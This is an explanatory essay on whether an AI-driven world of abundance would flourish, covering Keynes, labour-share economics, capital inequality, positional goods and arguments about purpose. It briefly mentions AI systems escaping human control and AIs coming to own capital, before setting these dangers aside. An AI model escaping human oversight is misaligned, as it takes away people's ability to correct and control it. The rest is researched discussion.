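# AI abundance and human purpose: would a world without scarcity flourish, and would it last?

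## The promise of abundance and what could go wrong with it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), abundance means that AI and robots supply most goods and services at very low cost, so that people can meet their ordinary material needs. Heads of leading AI companies present it as the reward for building the technology well. Both the idea and the suspicion that people would not do well in such a world are much older than the technology. Most of the doubts are about the people rather than the machines: what they would live for, which of them would hold power, and whether a good arrangement would last.

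### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The best-known early forecast comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) at the start of the Great Depression. He thought capital might grow by 2 per cent a year and said technical efficiency was growing by more than 1 per cent. He estimated that compound growth at about those rates would make people in "progressive countries" four to eight times better off within a century, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. If there were no major wars and no large rise in population, humanity would then have solved, or nearly solved, what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence.

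Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying those needs puts them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, since the standard rises with everyone's income. Absolute needs have a limit, and he expected the rich countries to reach it sooner than most people supposed.

But Keynes also looked ahead to the age of leisure with "dread". He argued that evolution had fitted human beings for the struggle for subsistence, so ending the struggle would take away their traditional purpose, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. He collected no data and relied on his impressions of the society around him. He pointed to the wives of well-to-do men, whose wealth had relieved them of household tasks without giving them anything better to do, and to the rich in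 general, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at living without duties or ties.

Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week as a remedy for this worry, though readers usually take it as a forecast of how little work a rich society would need. He thought people would be so used to striving that everybody would need some work to be contented. He suggested sharing out whatever work remained, and thought three hours a day would satisfy most people. In the longer run, he was hopeful that people would learn to use their freedom better than the rich of his day.

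Keynes is usually thought to have been right about economic growth but to have overestimated how far working hours would fall. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. Over the same period, men's paid work fell from 2,500 hours a year to 1,840, whereas the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted would come to 780. Meanwhile, the economist Richard Freeman points out, the proportion of women in paid work rose greatly in every country.

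Economists have several explanations for why working hours have not fallen as far as Keynes expected. A higher wage lets a worker afford more leisure, but it also makes each hour off more expensive in lost pay, and this second effect may have been stronger than Keynes assumed. New goods created new wants, advertising changed tastes, and people spent money to keep up with their neighbours, which Keynes had classed as a relative need. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames distribution, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. The claim that hours stopped falling does not fit British men very well. In the figures that Crafts uses, their hours fell by about 12 per cent in the thirty years to 1981 and about 11 per cent in the thirty years after.

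Crafts's own answer is that people took much of their leisure in retirement. A 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect 4.7 years of retirement; in 2011 he could expect 16.4. Over a whole adult life, waking hours free of paid work rose by 58 per cent. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have predicted a 53 per cent rise, based on the population forecasts of the 1930s, a fifteen-hour week and retirement at 65. Long retirements also help explain long working weeks, because people have to save for retirement. A man retiring at 65 in 2011 needed a fund about 1.6 times as large as in 1931 to support the same yearly spending.

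The 58 per cent figure somewhat overstates the gain in leisure because it includes housework and other unpaid work, of which men now do far more. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, probably less than Keynes would have expected. Still, the general pattern also appears outside Britain. *The Figure*, from the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse, gives a lifetime average of roughly 20 hours of work a week for a 20-year-old university student today, compared with more than 40 for a counterpart born in 1930.

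The people who now have this leisure are not much like Keynes's idle rich. Crafts cites surveys from 2011 to 2015 in which Britons aged 65 and 70 rated their lives at about 7.8 out of ten, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But they are an imperfect guide to a life in which nobody ever needed to work, because most of them had spent years working and they lived among people who still had jobs.

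AI might also affect work differently from the machines Keynes's grandchildren lived with. Those twentieth-century machines made an hour of human work more valuable, and people had some choice about whether to take the gain as goods or as time. If AI can do nearly every task cheaply, an hour of human work may fetch very little, leaving people with free time whether they want it or not.

### What the AI companies promise

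As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use them. But most households still live on what their members earn, so abundance remains a forecast.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, calls the forecast "radical abundance". He explained it most concretely in an interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. If AI helps scientists achieve fusion power, much better batteries or new superconductors, energy would cost next to nothing. Cheap energy would make it affordable to desalinate seawater, ending water shortages, and to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, making it possible to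 mine asteroids. One person's gain in resources would then no longer have to be another's loss.

Each step in that chain still has to be engineered, and Hassabis allowed that the infrastructure in space would take decades. Perrigo objected that land is finite and that someone will own the asteroid mines. Hassabis conceded much of this, saying that people will probably still want power and that politics will have to deal with that. He claimed only that scarcity of resources is a major source of conflict and inequality, and that AI could end that scarcity.

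In February 2026, Demis Hassabis predicted a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). Later that year he suggested that AI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a calculation by the economics writer Noah Smith of what this would mean literally. American living standards rose fivefold between 1870 and 1970, so ten times that effect in a tenth of the time is a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or growth of 48 per cent a year. The remark is probably better read as a figure of speech.

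In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if everything goes right, five to ten years of powerful AI could defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and bring a renaissance of liberal democracy. He has suggested that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. At those rates it would grow eightfold, the top of Keynes's range, in about 11 to 22 years instead of a hundred.

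Elon Musk put it most boldly, promising in 2023 that there would be "no scarcity" and that everyone could have whatever goods and services they want. The economist Betsey Stevenson quotes him alongside Amodei and Hassabis in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual tasks.) She adds that economists tend to be more sceptical about such rapid growth, though most accept that a new era of fast development is possible.

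All three men run companies that build AI, so none of them is a neutral forecaster, but Hassabis and Amodei are fairly open about what they have not worked out. Amodei thought the question of work and meaning was harder than the ones about disease, poverty and government. He tended to think that meaning would survive, because it comes mostly from human relationships. He found the economic side more difficult. He thought the present economic system would stop making sense in the long run, and that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be only a small part of the solution. He was blunter in his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that "In the end AI will be able to do everything" and described his proposals for taxation and for helping displaced workers as ways to gain time.

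Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, likewise asks which economic models a world after scarcity would need, what values people would want to live by, and what meaning and purpose would be. His company, DeepMind, has sought help with these questions. In the talk *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), given at DeepMind's London office in July, the economist Tyler Cowen asked an audience that included many philosophers where meaning will come from. Two months later the DeepMind Institute published the essay *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), in which the Cambridge researcher Stephen Cave argues that people need to decide which transformations they want as well as avert catastrophe.

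### What abundance would and would not settle

Abundance guarantees a supply of food, housing, medicine and a great deal of comfort. But it does not create more seafront, and it cannot put everyone at the top of a ranking, so people would still have what Keynes called relative needs, which they satisfy only by being better off than others.

Abundance is also not the same as happiness, meaning or freedom, and a person can have one of these without the others. Psychologists measure happiness partly through life satisfaction, which is how well people rate their lives overall. Meaning is whether people feel that their lives have an important purpose. Stevenson finds no clear link between meaning and income, although life satisfaction does have one. Amodei imagines an AI that takes away a person's freedom by watching his every move and telling him what to do and say at all times. Even if the advice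 were excellent, the person's "good" life, in Amodei's scare quotes, would have no freedom in it and no pride in having accomplished anything.

To flourish, a society needs more than abundance. Its people must also be broadly satisfied with their lives, have purposes they care about, and have a real say in how they live. Flourishing is stable if it tends to return after a disturbance. A marble can rest at the bottom of a bowl or on top of an upturned one, but only the marble at the bottom rolls back after a knock. Similarly, a survey that found everybody content in the first decade of abundance would not show whether that contentment could survive a failure of the machines, an attempt to seize power, or a generation that had never learned to do anything difficult. Stability also differs from lock-in, where nobody can change the state of affairs any longer, whether it is good or bad. A flourishing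 society can keep changing its laws and customs, and probably has to in order to recover from its mistakes.

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns systems that escape human control, or people who use AI to kill or conquer. This section assumes that those dangers pass and that AI does roughly what people ask of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from a similar premise and describes a world in which no practical purpose requires human effort. The assumption is optimistic, but it leaves open who directs the AI and what happens to everyone else.

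Even on these terms, people expect such a world to fail in four main ways. People may lose their sense of purpose because nobody needs anything they can do. They may fight over who controls the machines, since whoever controls the supply of everything has power over everyone who depends on it. They may divide over values, as conflicts about religion, morality and the future replace conflicts over material goods. Or they may come to depend on systems they no longer understand and so cannot correct or do without.

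Novelists described two of these early. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), a small class of engineers and managers runs the automatic factories, which keep everyone else housed, fed and supplied with appliances. People who have lost their jobs can join the army or a public-works corps, and they are wretched because they know the country would get along fine without them. They eventually revolt and smash the machines, but some of them are soon cheerfully putting one back together. Amodei also uses "Player piano" as the title of the part of his essay on jobs and wealth.

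E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about dependence. People live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation at the touch of a button. Over the generations, they have stopped understanding the Machine as a whole. When the music begins to jar and the air turns foul, they complain to a committee and learn that the repair equipment also needs repair. They get used to each new fault until the Machine stops and they die.

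## What full automation does to wages, wealth and scarcity

In Vonnegut's novel, the automatic factories still need a class of engineers and managers. Full automation would make even those people unnecessary, and it would probably arrive in stages. At first a machine takes over one step, such as assembling a phone, while people still mine the metals, design the chips and repair the assembly robots. Then AI and robots take over those steps too. Eventually they also build and maintain the machines, the power stations and the next generation of robots, so nobody has to work anywhere along the supply chain.

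No industry has reached full automation. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell pointed out that labour still contributes about half the value of American computers and electronics, including the work that went into the components and the machines.

When machines can make machines, growth no longer depends on the number of workers. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose a robot could build one new robot a year if it did nothing else. If owners assign 30 per cent of robots to building and 10 per cent of the stock wears out each year, the number of robots grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles in about four years, even without human work.

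### How output divides between workers and owners

All income goes either to workers as wages or to the owners of capital, which here includes machines, buildings, land and company shares. The share that goes to wages, called the labour share, has long been around 60 per cent. In the United States it fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since official records began in 1947, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Gregory Daco told the magazine that the productivity gains behind this came mainly from a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and investment, and hardly at all from AI. Some economists also suspect that changes in accounting explain much of the longer decline. The current figure is therefore poor evidence about what AI will do to the labour share.

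Economists often think about the question with a formula called a production function, which gives the output of an economy from its capital and labour:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The number r, which is at most 1, sets how easily machines can replace workers. The usual way to express this is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms respond by using about 20 per cent more machines per worker. If firms compete, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, and the labour share is

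(1 − a)L^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r].

With a = 1/3 and one unit each of labour and capital, output is 1 and the labour share is 67 per cent, whatever the elasticity. Suppose capital then grows to 100 units while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage, as a multiple of the old wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 67% |
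| 2 | 16 | 4 | 17% |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 34 | 1 | 2% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, machines are of little use without workers to run them. Multiplying capital by 100 raises output by only half, and workers become so scarce relative to machines that they receive nearly all the income. The owners' total income falls from 33% of the original output to less than 1%.

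At an elasticity of 2, wages quadruple but the owners' income grows fortyfold, so the labour share drops to about 17 per cent. A falling labour share can even help wages, though people often confuse the two. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that for any ratio of capital to labour there is some labour share at which wages are highest. The table shows the same pattern, with the highest wages in the middle rows. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is still above that point in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that its decline accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

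The last row is the limiting case. With r = 1 the formula becomes addition, Y = aK + (1 − a)L, and a firm can always replace a worker with a fixed number of machines. Extra machines no longer make a worker more productive, so adding capital doesn't change the wage. The cost of machines also limits the wage. If a robot that does a person's whole job costs $10,000 a year to own and run, no employer will pay a person more than that. If better technology cuts the cost to $1,000, the wage can't exceed $1,000. Robots would also make many of the things workers buy cheaper, but not necessarily land for housing, and the wage could fall below what it costs to keep a person alive.

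Trammell does not think this is the most likely result for wages. Robots will probably be much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so their owners would gain by using them for the first kind and hiring people for the second. He compares people to Italians, who benefit from trading with a much larger world. But he also thinks wages might fall to zero. Patel adds that in a factory or office organised around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people, a human worker might slow everything down so much that hiring one would not be worthwhile at any wage.

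### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

If most income goes to owners, it matters a great deal who the owners are. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) approach this question through economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In his account, only shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process.

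Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was below 1. They compare capital with water in a desert. A few families who own all the oases can charge a high price, but if they keep digging new ones, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. In the same way, when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered the return on it and raised wages. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that machines have not been an easy substitute for American workers. Full automation would end this effect on returns and wages, because robots that need no workers remain useful however many there are.

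Full automation would begin with income and wealth already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would also be 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mainly their own homes, and an ordinary house near Kansas City adds nothing to an economy of robots and data centres. Companies would gain value, and the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

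Inequality would settle at some such level if everyone then saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return, but Trammell and Patel expect neither. Suppose one family's fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and another's by 8 per cent. The ratio of the first fortune to the second would be about six times its starting value after a century, and about 39 times after two. That ratio can grow without limit, even though the Gini coefficient cannot go above 1. One reason to expect such differences in returns is that the fastest-growing companies are often private, which keeps small investors out. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

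The usual ways of catching up would also disappear. Nobody could work their way to a fortune, and an heir who squandered one could never earn it back. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing machines and know-how for workers who were producing little, but they would lose that advantage. Trammell and Patel argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who saved the most and invested for the very long run.

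They conclude that more or less the only way to prevent this would be a steeply progressive global tax on capital. The tax would have to be global because capital moves easily. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, investors who send all their new investment to a low-tax country need about a decade to build up twice as much there as in the high-tax one. At 100 per cent, they need less than a year. A tax on land and other natural resources would avoid the problem, but those resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income.

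### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may well make substitution easier and raise the owners' share, but disputes that a rising share must reach 100 per cent. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to keep growing without end, and people will add capital only as long as it pays. The return has to cover the value that machines lose each year and also reward savers for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, capital must earn at least 33 per cent, however much of it there already is.

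In the earlier example, the outcome depends heavily on the return investors require. At an elasticity of 2, the return on an extra unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below 11 per cent. If investors require only 8 per cent, they keep adding capital indefinitely and the labour share approaches zero. If they require 15 per cent, they stop at about 33 units of capital, when the labour share is 26 per cent. If they require 33 per cent, they add almost no capital.

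The floor would not stay at 11 per cent, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones more productive. Albrecht's argument shows that easy substitution alone does not imply a labour share of zero, but it gives little reason to expect the share to stay near its present level. He thinks capital's share could reach 70 or 80 per cent. The difference between a low labour share and none still matters for inequality. If wages made up a quarter of all income and everyone earned the same wage, the Gini coefficient could not exceed 0.75 even if one family owned all the capital, though a coefficient of 0.75 would still be higher than South Africa's in 2014.

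Albrecht also thinks the proposed tax would hurt the people it is meant to help, at least while wages still matter. Savers who insist on a certain after-tax return would respond by investing in fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. A worldwide tax would stop savers from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing. This objection weakens as wages fall toward zero, because the tax can then do less to lower them.

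Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds such arguments irrelevant because Trammell and Patel describe a world where machines have already replaced labour completely. He agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it basic math. But he doubts their unstated premises that people rather than AIs will own the capital, that people will still control what happens to it, and that property rights will hold even when someone claims a galaxy. If AIs could own property, the compounding that favours patient investors would favour the AIs, and human owners, both rich and poor, would fall behind.

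Mowshowitz is also not sure that inequality would be a problem. He would happily take freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. He worries more that great wealth soon turns into power, and that people with neither capital nor useful labour would depend on redistribution or charity to survive. In a world that rich, a very small tax could support them, if somebody were willing and able to collect it.

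### Will people still pay for people?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson disputes the premise that human work will lose its value. He notes in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1 per cent did two centuries later, because people had moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects the next new jobs to be ones that people value because a human does them, in art, entertainment and everything that surrounds courtship. He also thinks Trammell and Patel are inconsistent. If people in a world of plenty are still human enough to be jealous of those who own more, they will presumably still want one another's work.

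This preference would not need to be strong to have a large effect. Trammell imagines people who get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from things only humans can provide, such as live concerts:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices reflect what the last unit adds. With one unit each of machine-made goods and human services, people spend 91 per cent of their money on the machine-made goods. If the supply of machine-made goods rises to ten units while human services stay at one, another machine-made good is worth almost nothing, and 99 per cent of spending goes to human services. People would still get most of their satisfaction from machine-made goods, just as they now depend on water but spend very little on it.

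Some experimental evidence supports the preference itself. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that human-made prints gained 44 per cent in value when only one copy existed instead of many. AI-generated prints gained only 21 per cent, apparently because buyers felt that a machine could always make more. Imas expects rich societies to spend a growing part of their income on what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of the product. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters as well as artists. The richest fifth of American households already spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

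Art is an easy case for this theory, since buyers of art have always cared who made it. It is less clear that patients would pay extra for a human diagnosis once a machine's was plainly better. Trammell objects more generally that machines would not go on making the same goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, and will then spend everything on singers. A thousand years later, singers' share of income is still close to zero, because people invented cars and telephones. All wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Advanced AI would presumably invent new things to want much faster than people have.

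Human services also take up the customer's time. A concert by human musicians lasts an evening, and if machines can offer a far more enjoyable way to spend it, many people would skip the concert even if it were free. Trammell points out that people already spend more in total on films than on live theatre.

Imas concedes that the labour share may fall, and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell expects it to approach zero eventually, though he told Patel that it "could go either way". They largely agree on the mechanism but differ on whether people will tire of machine-made goods faster than AI can develop new ones, and nobody has the data to settle that. Imas says economists lack good measurements of how demand responds to price even for most of today's goods, let alone for goods that do not exist yet.

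### What stays scarce

Some things would remain scarce even under full automation, because machines cannot make more of them. The economist Fred Hirsch called many of them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A good is positional if its value to one person depends on others having less of it. For example, one spectator can see better by standing on tiptoe, but not if the whole crowd does it.

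Land in a good location is the clearest example. Suppose a bay has room for 100 villas, and 1,000 families would each spend up to a fifth of their income to rent one. The 100 richest families get the villas, and the rent settles just above the most the 101st-richest family would pay. If that family earns $200,000 a year, the rent is about $40,000. If every income then rises tenfold, that family earns $2 million and would pay up to $400,000, so the rent rises to about $400,000. The same 100 families get the villas, and the other 900 still can't rent one despite being ten times richer. The landlords collect ten times as much rent for the same villas.

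If AI raises owners' incomes much more than workers', some families will lose what they have. A dentist who could afford a home by the bay when dentists were well paid would lose it to someone with shares in a robot company. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but not of ordinary houses around Kansas City. So a home in a particular place could become harder to get than it is now, even if abundance makes a good home easy to get elsewhere.

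Technology can ease this kind of scarcity a little. Faster transport brings more coastline within reach, and builders can reclaim land or make a convincing artificial bay. That helps families who want sun and water, but not those who want to live where only 100 families can.

Status is scarce by definition, and so is exclusivity. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, participants were willing to pay about twice as much for a product once they learned that some people, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. If people value exclusion for its own sake, producing more for everyone cannot satisfy them. Thompson makes a similar point about happiness in the age of social media, where people whose comforts would have astonished their grandparents compare themselves with strangers on private jets.

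Trammell doubts that status-seeking would keep people in work, even if the rich competed to employ human cooks and musicians. The rich can also compete by owning things that make money, such as football teams or rocket companies, or by having the largest fortune. Those who compete in this way reinvest more, so in time they will hold most of the wealth, and little of what they spend will go on wages.

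Some goods are scarce because people use them to outdo one another. If both sides in a lawsuit spend ten times as much on AI lawyers, neither is more likely to win. The same is true of much advertising and many weapons. Such contests can absorb a great deal of the new wealth and leave everyone in roughly the same position as before.

Human attention is also limited, because there are only so many people, each with about 16 waking hours a day. One performer can gain an audience only if something else loses it. AI could give everyone a tireless listener, but not a large human following or more time with a particular busy friend. Even if attention stays scarce, people may not be able to earn a living from it, because machines would compete for it too.

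### What "post-scarcity" can mean

In a literal post-scarcity world, nobody would have to give up one thing to get another. That cannot happen while time is limited and people want the same places, partners or ranks. Ordinary goods would also be limited. Natural resources earn a small share of world income today, but Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise eventually towards 100 per cent if people, or their machines, fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

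The word makes more sense as a claim about particular goods. Food, clothing, medicine, energy and a decent home somewhere could become so cheap, compared with what people have to spend, that hardly anyone would think about the cost, as with tap water in rich countries now. But people would still need something to spend. A person with no wage, no capital and no right to support cannot buy a loaf of bread even if it costs a cent, and the owners of the robots that could bake it may use them for something else.

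## The argument that being unneeded removes purpose

Suppose the owners of the robots share what the robots produce, or a government makes them, so that everyone can live well without working. People would have plenty of time, but nobody would need what they did with it. Bill Gates has written that he fears this outcome and wonders what purpose people would have if they solved problems like hunger and disease. The philosopher Harvey Lederman cites him in an essay for the University of Texas magazine *Life & Letters* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, calls the loss of purpose "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living.

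### The argument in steps

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of being unneeded. Under shallow redundancy, people have no jobs because machines do all paid work better and more cheaply. People can still study, garden or train for a marathon, and Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure could largely make up for the loss of jobs. Under deep redundancy, machines make even those activities unnecessary. He imagines tiny robots that condition a person's muscles during sleep, and an AI that edits the brain to add knowledge and skills without study. In his review of the book, the writer Calum Chace gives shopping and collecting antiques as further examples, and even parenting, since robots could be better parents.

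Deep redundancy is what makes a world post-instrumental. The argument that nobody in such a world could have a purpose has three premises:

1. A life has purpose only if the person's effort makes a difference to something that matters.
2. Effort makes a difference only if people could not have had an equally good result without it.
3. In a post-instrumental world, people can have every result, at least as good, without human effort.

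If all three are true, nobody's effort makes a difference and nobody's life has purpose.

A woman studies Japanese for three years so that she can read Japanese novels. Her study has a point because it leads to something she values. If she had copied out random letters instead, she would have worked just as hard for nothing, which is the idea behind premise 1. But if she could have gone to bed one night and woken up fluent, then by the standard in premise 2 her study made no difference. It did teach her Japanese, but she could have had the same knowledge without it. Premise 3 extends this to everything anyone might try to do, from getting fit to curing a disease.

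Bostrom compares extreme cases, such as installing a language in a brain, to a particle accelerator, because they help isolate the basic parts of what people value. Today, anyone who wants to know Japanese has to study it, so there is little reason to ask whether studying would be worth anything on its own.

Bostrom is optimistic about life in his utopia and does not accept the argument's conclusion. But he acknowledges that an influential theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz supports the argument. Metz holds that people lead meaningful lives partly by turning towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Nobody can do that if human effort is entirely redundant.

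### Why this is worse than unemployment

John Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, reaches a similar worry although he dislikes work. A law lecturer in Galway who writes about the philosophy of technology, he thinks paid work is bad for most people most of the time and wants machines to take it over. He is much less happy about what the same machines could do to the rest of life, and describes five threats:

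- Severance: machines cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, so people achieve less.
- Agency: people become passive recipients of benefits and stop contributing to others or exercising their virtues.
- Attention: technology distracts people from what matters to them.
- Opacity: the world becomes so hard to understand that people fall into what Danaher calls "techno-superstition".
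- Autonomy: machines manipulate people and narrow the options they see.

Machines could distract, baffle and manipulate people even if everyone had a job. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu links only severance and agency closely to the loss of work.

Both differ from ordinary unemployment. Someone who loses a job today loses a wage, which a basic income could replace. In *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia* (2020), an interview for the podcast Mindscape, Danaher lists four other things people get from work: mastery of a skill, a community, a way to contribute to society, and recognition. He doubts a job is the only place to find them. An unemployed nurse can still look after a sick neighbour, and an unemployed chemist might still discover something.

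Severance would undermine these activities too, because a machine would give better care and make the discovery sooner. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, calls this a paradox, because automation powerful enough to free people from work would also take over science and the relief of suffering, which are among the most satisfying things people could do with their freedom.

People can also suffer severance while they have a job. An official who signs whatever a computer recommends draws a salary but has no effect on the decisions. By contrast, Marinescu describes Hirayama, who cleans public toilets in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days* and escapes severance because he senses that his work matters and takes pride in it. She credits his attitude and thinks the particular job doesn't matter. But if machines cleaned the toilets, Hirayama would need something else to dedicate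 himself to, and under deep redundancy machines would do that better too.

The threat to agency concerns how people act, regardless of what they achieve. In philosophy, a moral agent is someone who can take responsibility for their actions, and a moral patient is any being that others can wrong or benefit. Adults are normally both. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argues that people who rely on machines will remain moral agents but will act as agents less and less. He suggests that agency may weaken without exercise, like a muscle. His example is the film *WALL-E*, in which well-meaning robots run a spaceship while the human passengers ride around in motorised chairs, consuming junk food and entertainment.

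Someone can lose agency even if their actions still affect the world. A man who plants a thousand trees because an AI told him to has changed the landscape, but the AI decided what he would do.

In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Berman Chan replies that Danaher still has to show that most people will give in to the temptation to let AI motivate them and make their personal decisions. This is a fair objection to the agency threat, since people could refuse the help, but it does not answer the severance threat. A researcher who refuses all AI help keeps her agency, but she saves nobody if she finds a cure for a disease ten years after a machine did.

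### Boredom, delusion and freeloading

People who worry about purpose often treat three different claims as one: that people would be bored, that they would feel fine when they shouldn't, and that they would lose their standing in society because they contribute nothing.

Technology that could put a knowledge of Japanese into a brain could presumably also remove boredom from it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* notes that people often call a drug trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives, so technology could probably produce a sense of meaning as well. Even now, people without jobs do not all feel bad. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research on people who do not work, finds that their everyday mood often stays stable, although losing a job involuntarily makes people less satisfied with their lives.

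But changing how people feel would not help if their feelings were mistaken. Bostrom cites Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired his brain to take intense delight in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Chace explains that Peer's life is profoundly boring even though he does not feel bored at all. More rewiring would make him happier with his life without making it less boring.

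This claim depends on what makes a life meaningful. If a life is meaningful whenever the person living it finds it so, Peer's life is meaningful. Under Metz's objective theory, a person can be wrong about whether their life is meaningful. Readers who pity Peer are probably using some objective standard too, even if they could not say exactly what it is.

The charge of freeloading rests on the claim about standing. In a podcast interview, Bostrom gave young children and retired people as examples of people who live well without working. The blog The AI Philosopher objects that children will contribute later and retired people already have, whereas people who live off machines all their lives would never contribute. The blogger recalls joining a student fraternity where 30 new members had to wait on tables and wash dishes for about 100 people. The others shunned, mocked or even beat anyone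 who did not do his share.

The fraternity had a reason to resent shirkers, since someone else had to wash every plate they left. If a machine washes the dishes, a man who stays in his chair makes no extra work for anyone. Freeloading in this sense requires someone else to do the extra work, and under abundance there might be no such person. Most people also do not think a severely disabled child has lower standing than other children because she will never be able to work.

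The author also argues that people value only what they earn, and would take no pride in achievements a brain chip gave them. This may be true, but it is a point about achievement, and would apply equally to someone who had worked hard all her life before getting the chip.

The objection is stronger as a point about respect. People who contribute know that others need them, and others have a reason to listen to them. A drug that stopped a man from minding that nobody needs him would still leave him unneeded. He would have to rely on people respecting him for something else, such as kindness or good company. Friends and families already respect people for these qualities, but governments and strangers have less reason to.

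### Does purpose require making a difference?

Some people want to make a unique contribution, but Astral Codex Ten points out that most people do not make one now. If a bus driver resigns, the company hires another and the passengers hardly notice. They could have had an equally good journey without her effort, so premise 2 implies that her effort makes no difference. If we think her work gives her a purpose, premise 2 is false.

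However, the argument is easy to repair. Its defenders could hold that effort makes a difference only if an equally good result requires some human effort. The bus driver passes this test even if another driver could replace her, because somebody has to drive the bus. She would fail it if the bus drove itself more safely than any human could, so the argument against purpose in a post-instrumental world would still work. The comparison with ordinary lives therefore shows that replaceable people can have a purpose, but not that people can have one when no human effort is needed.

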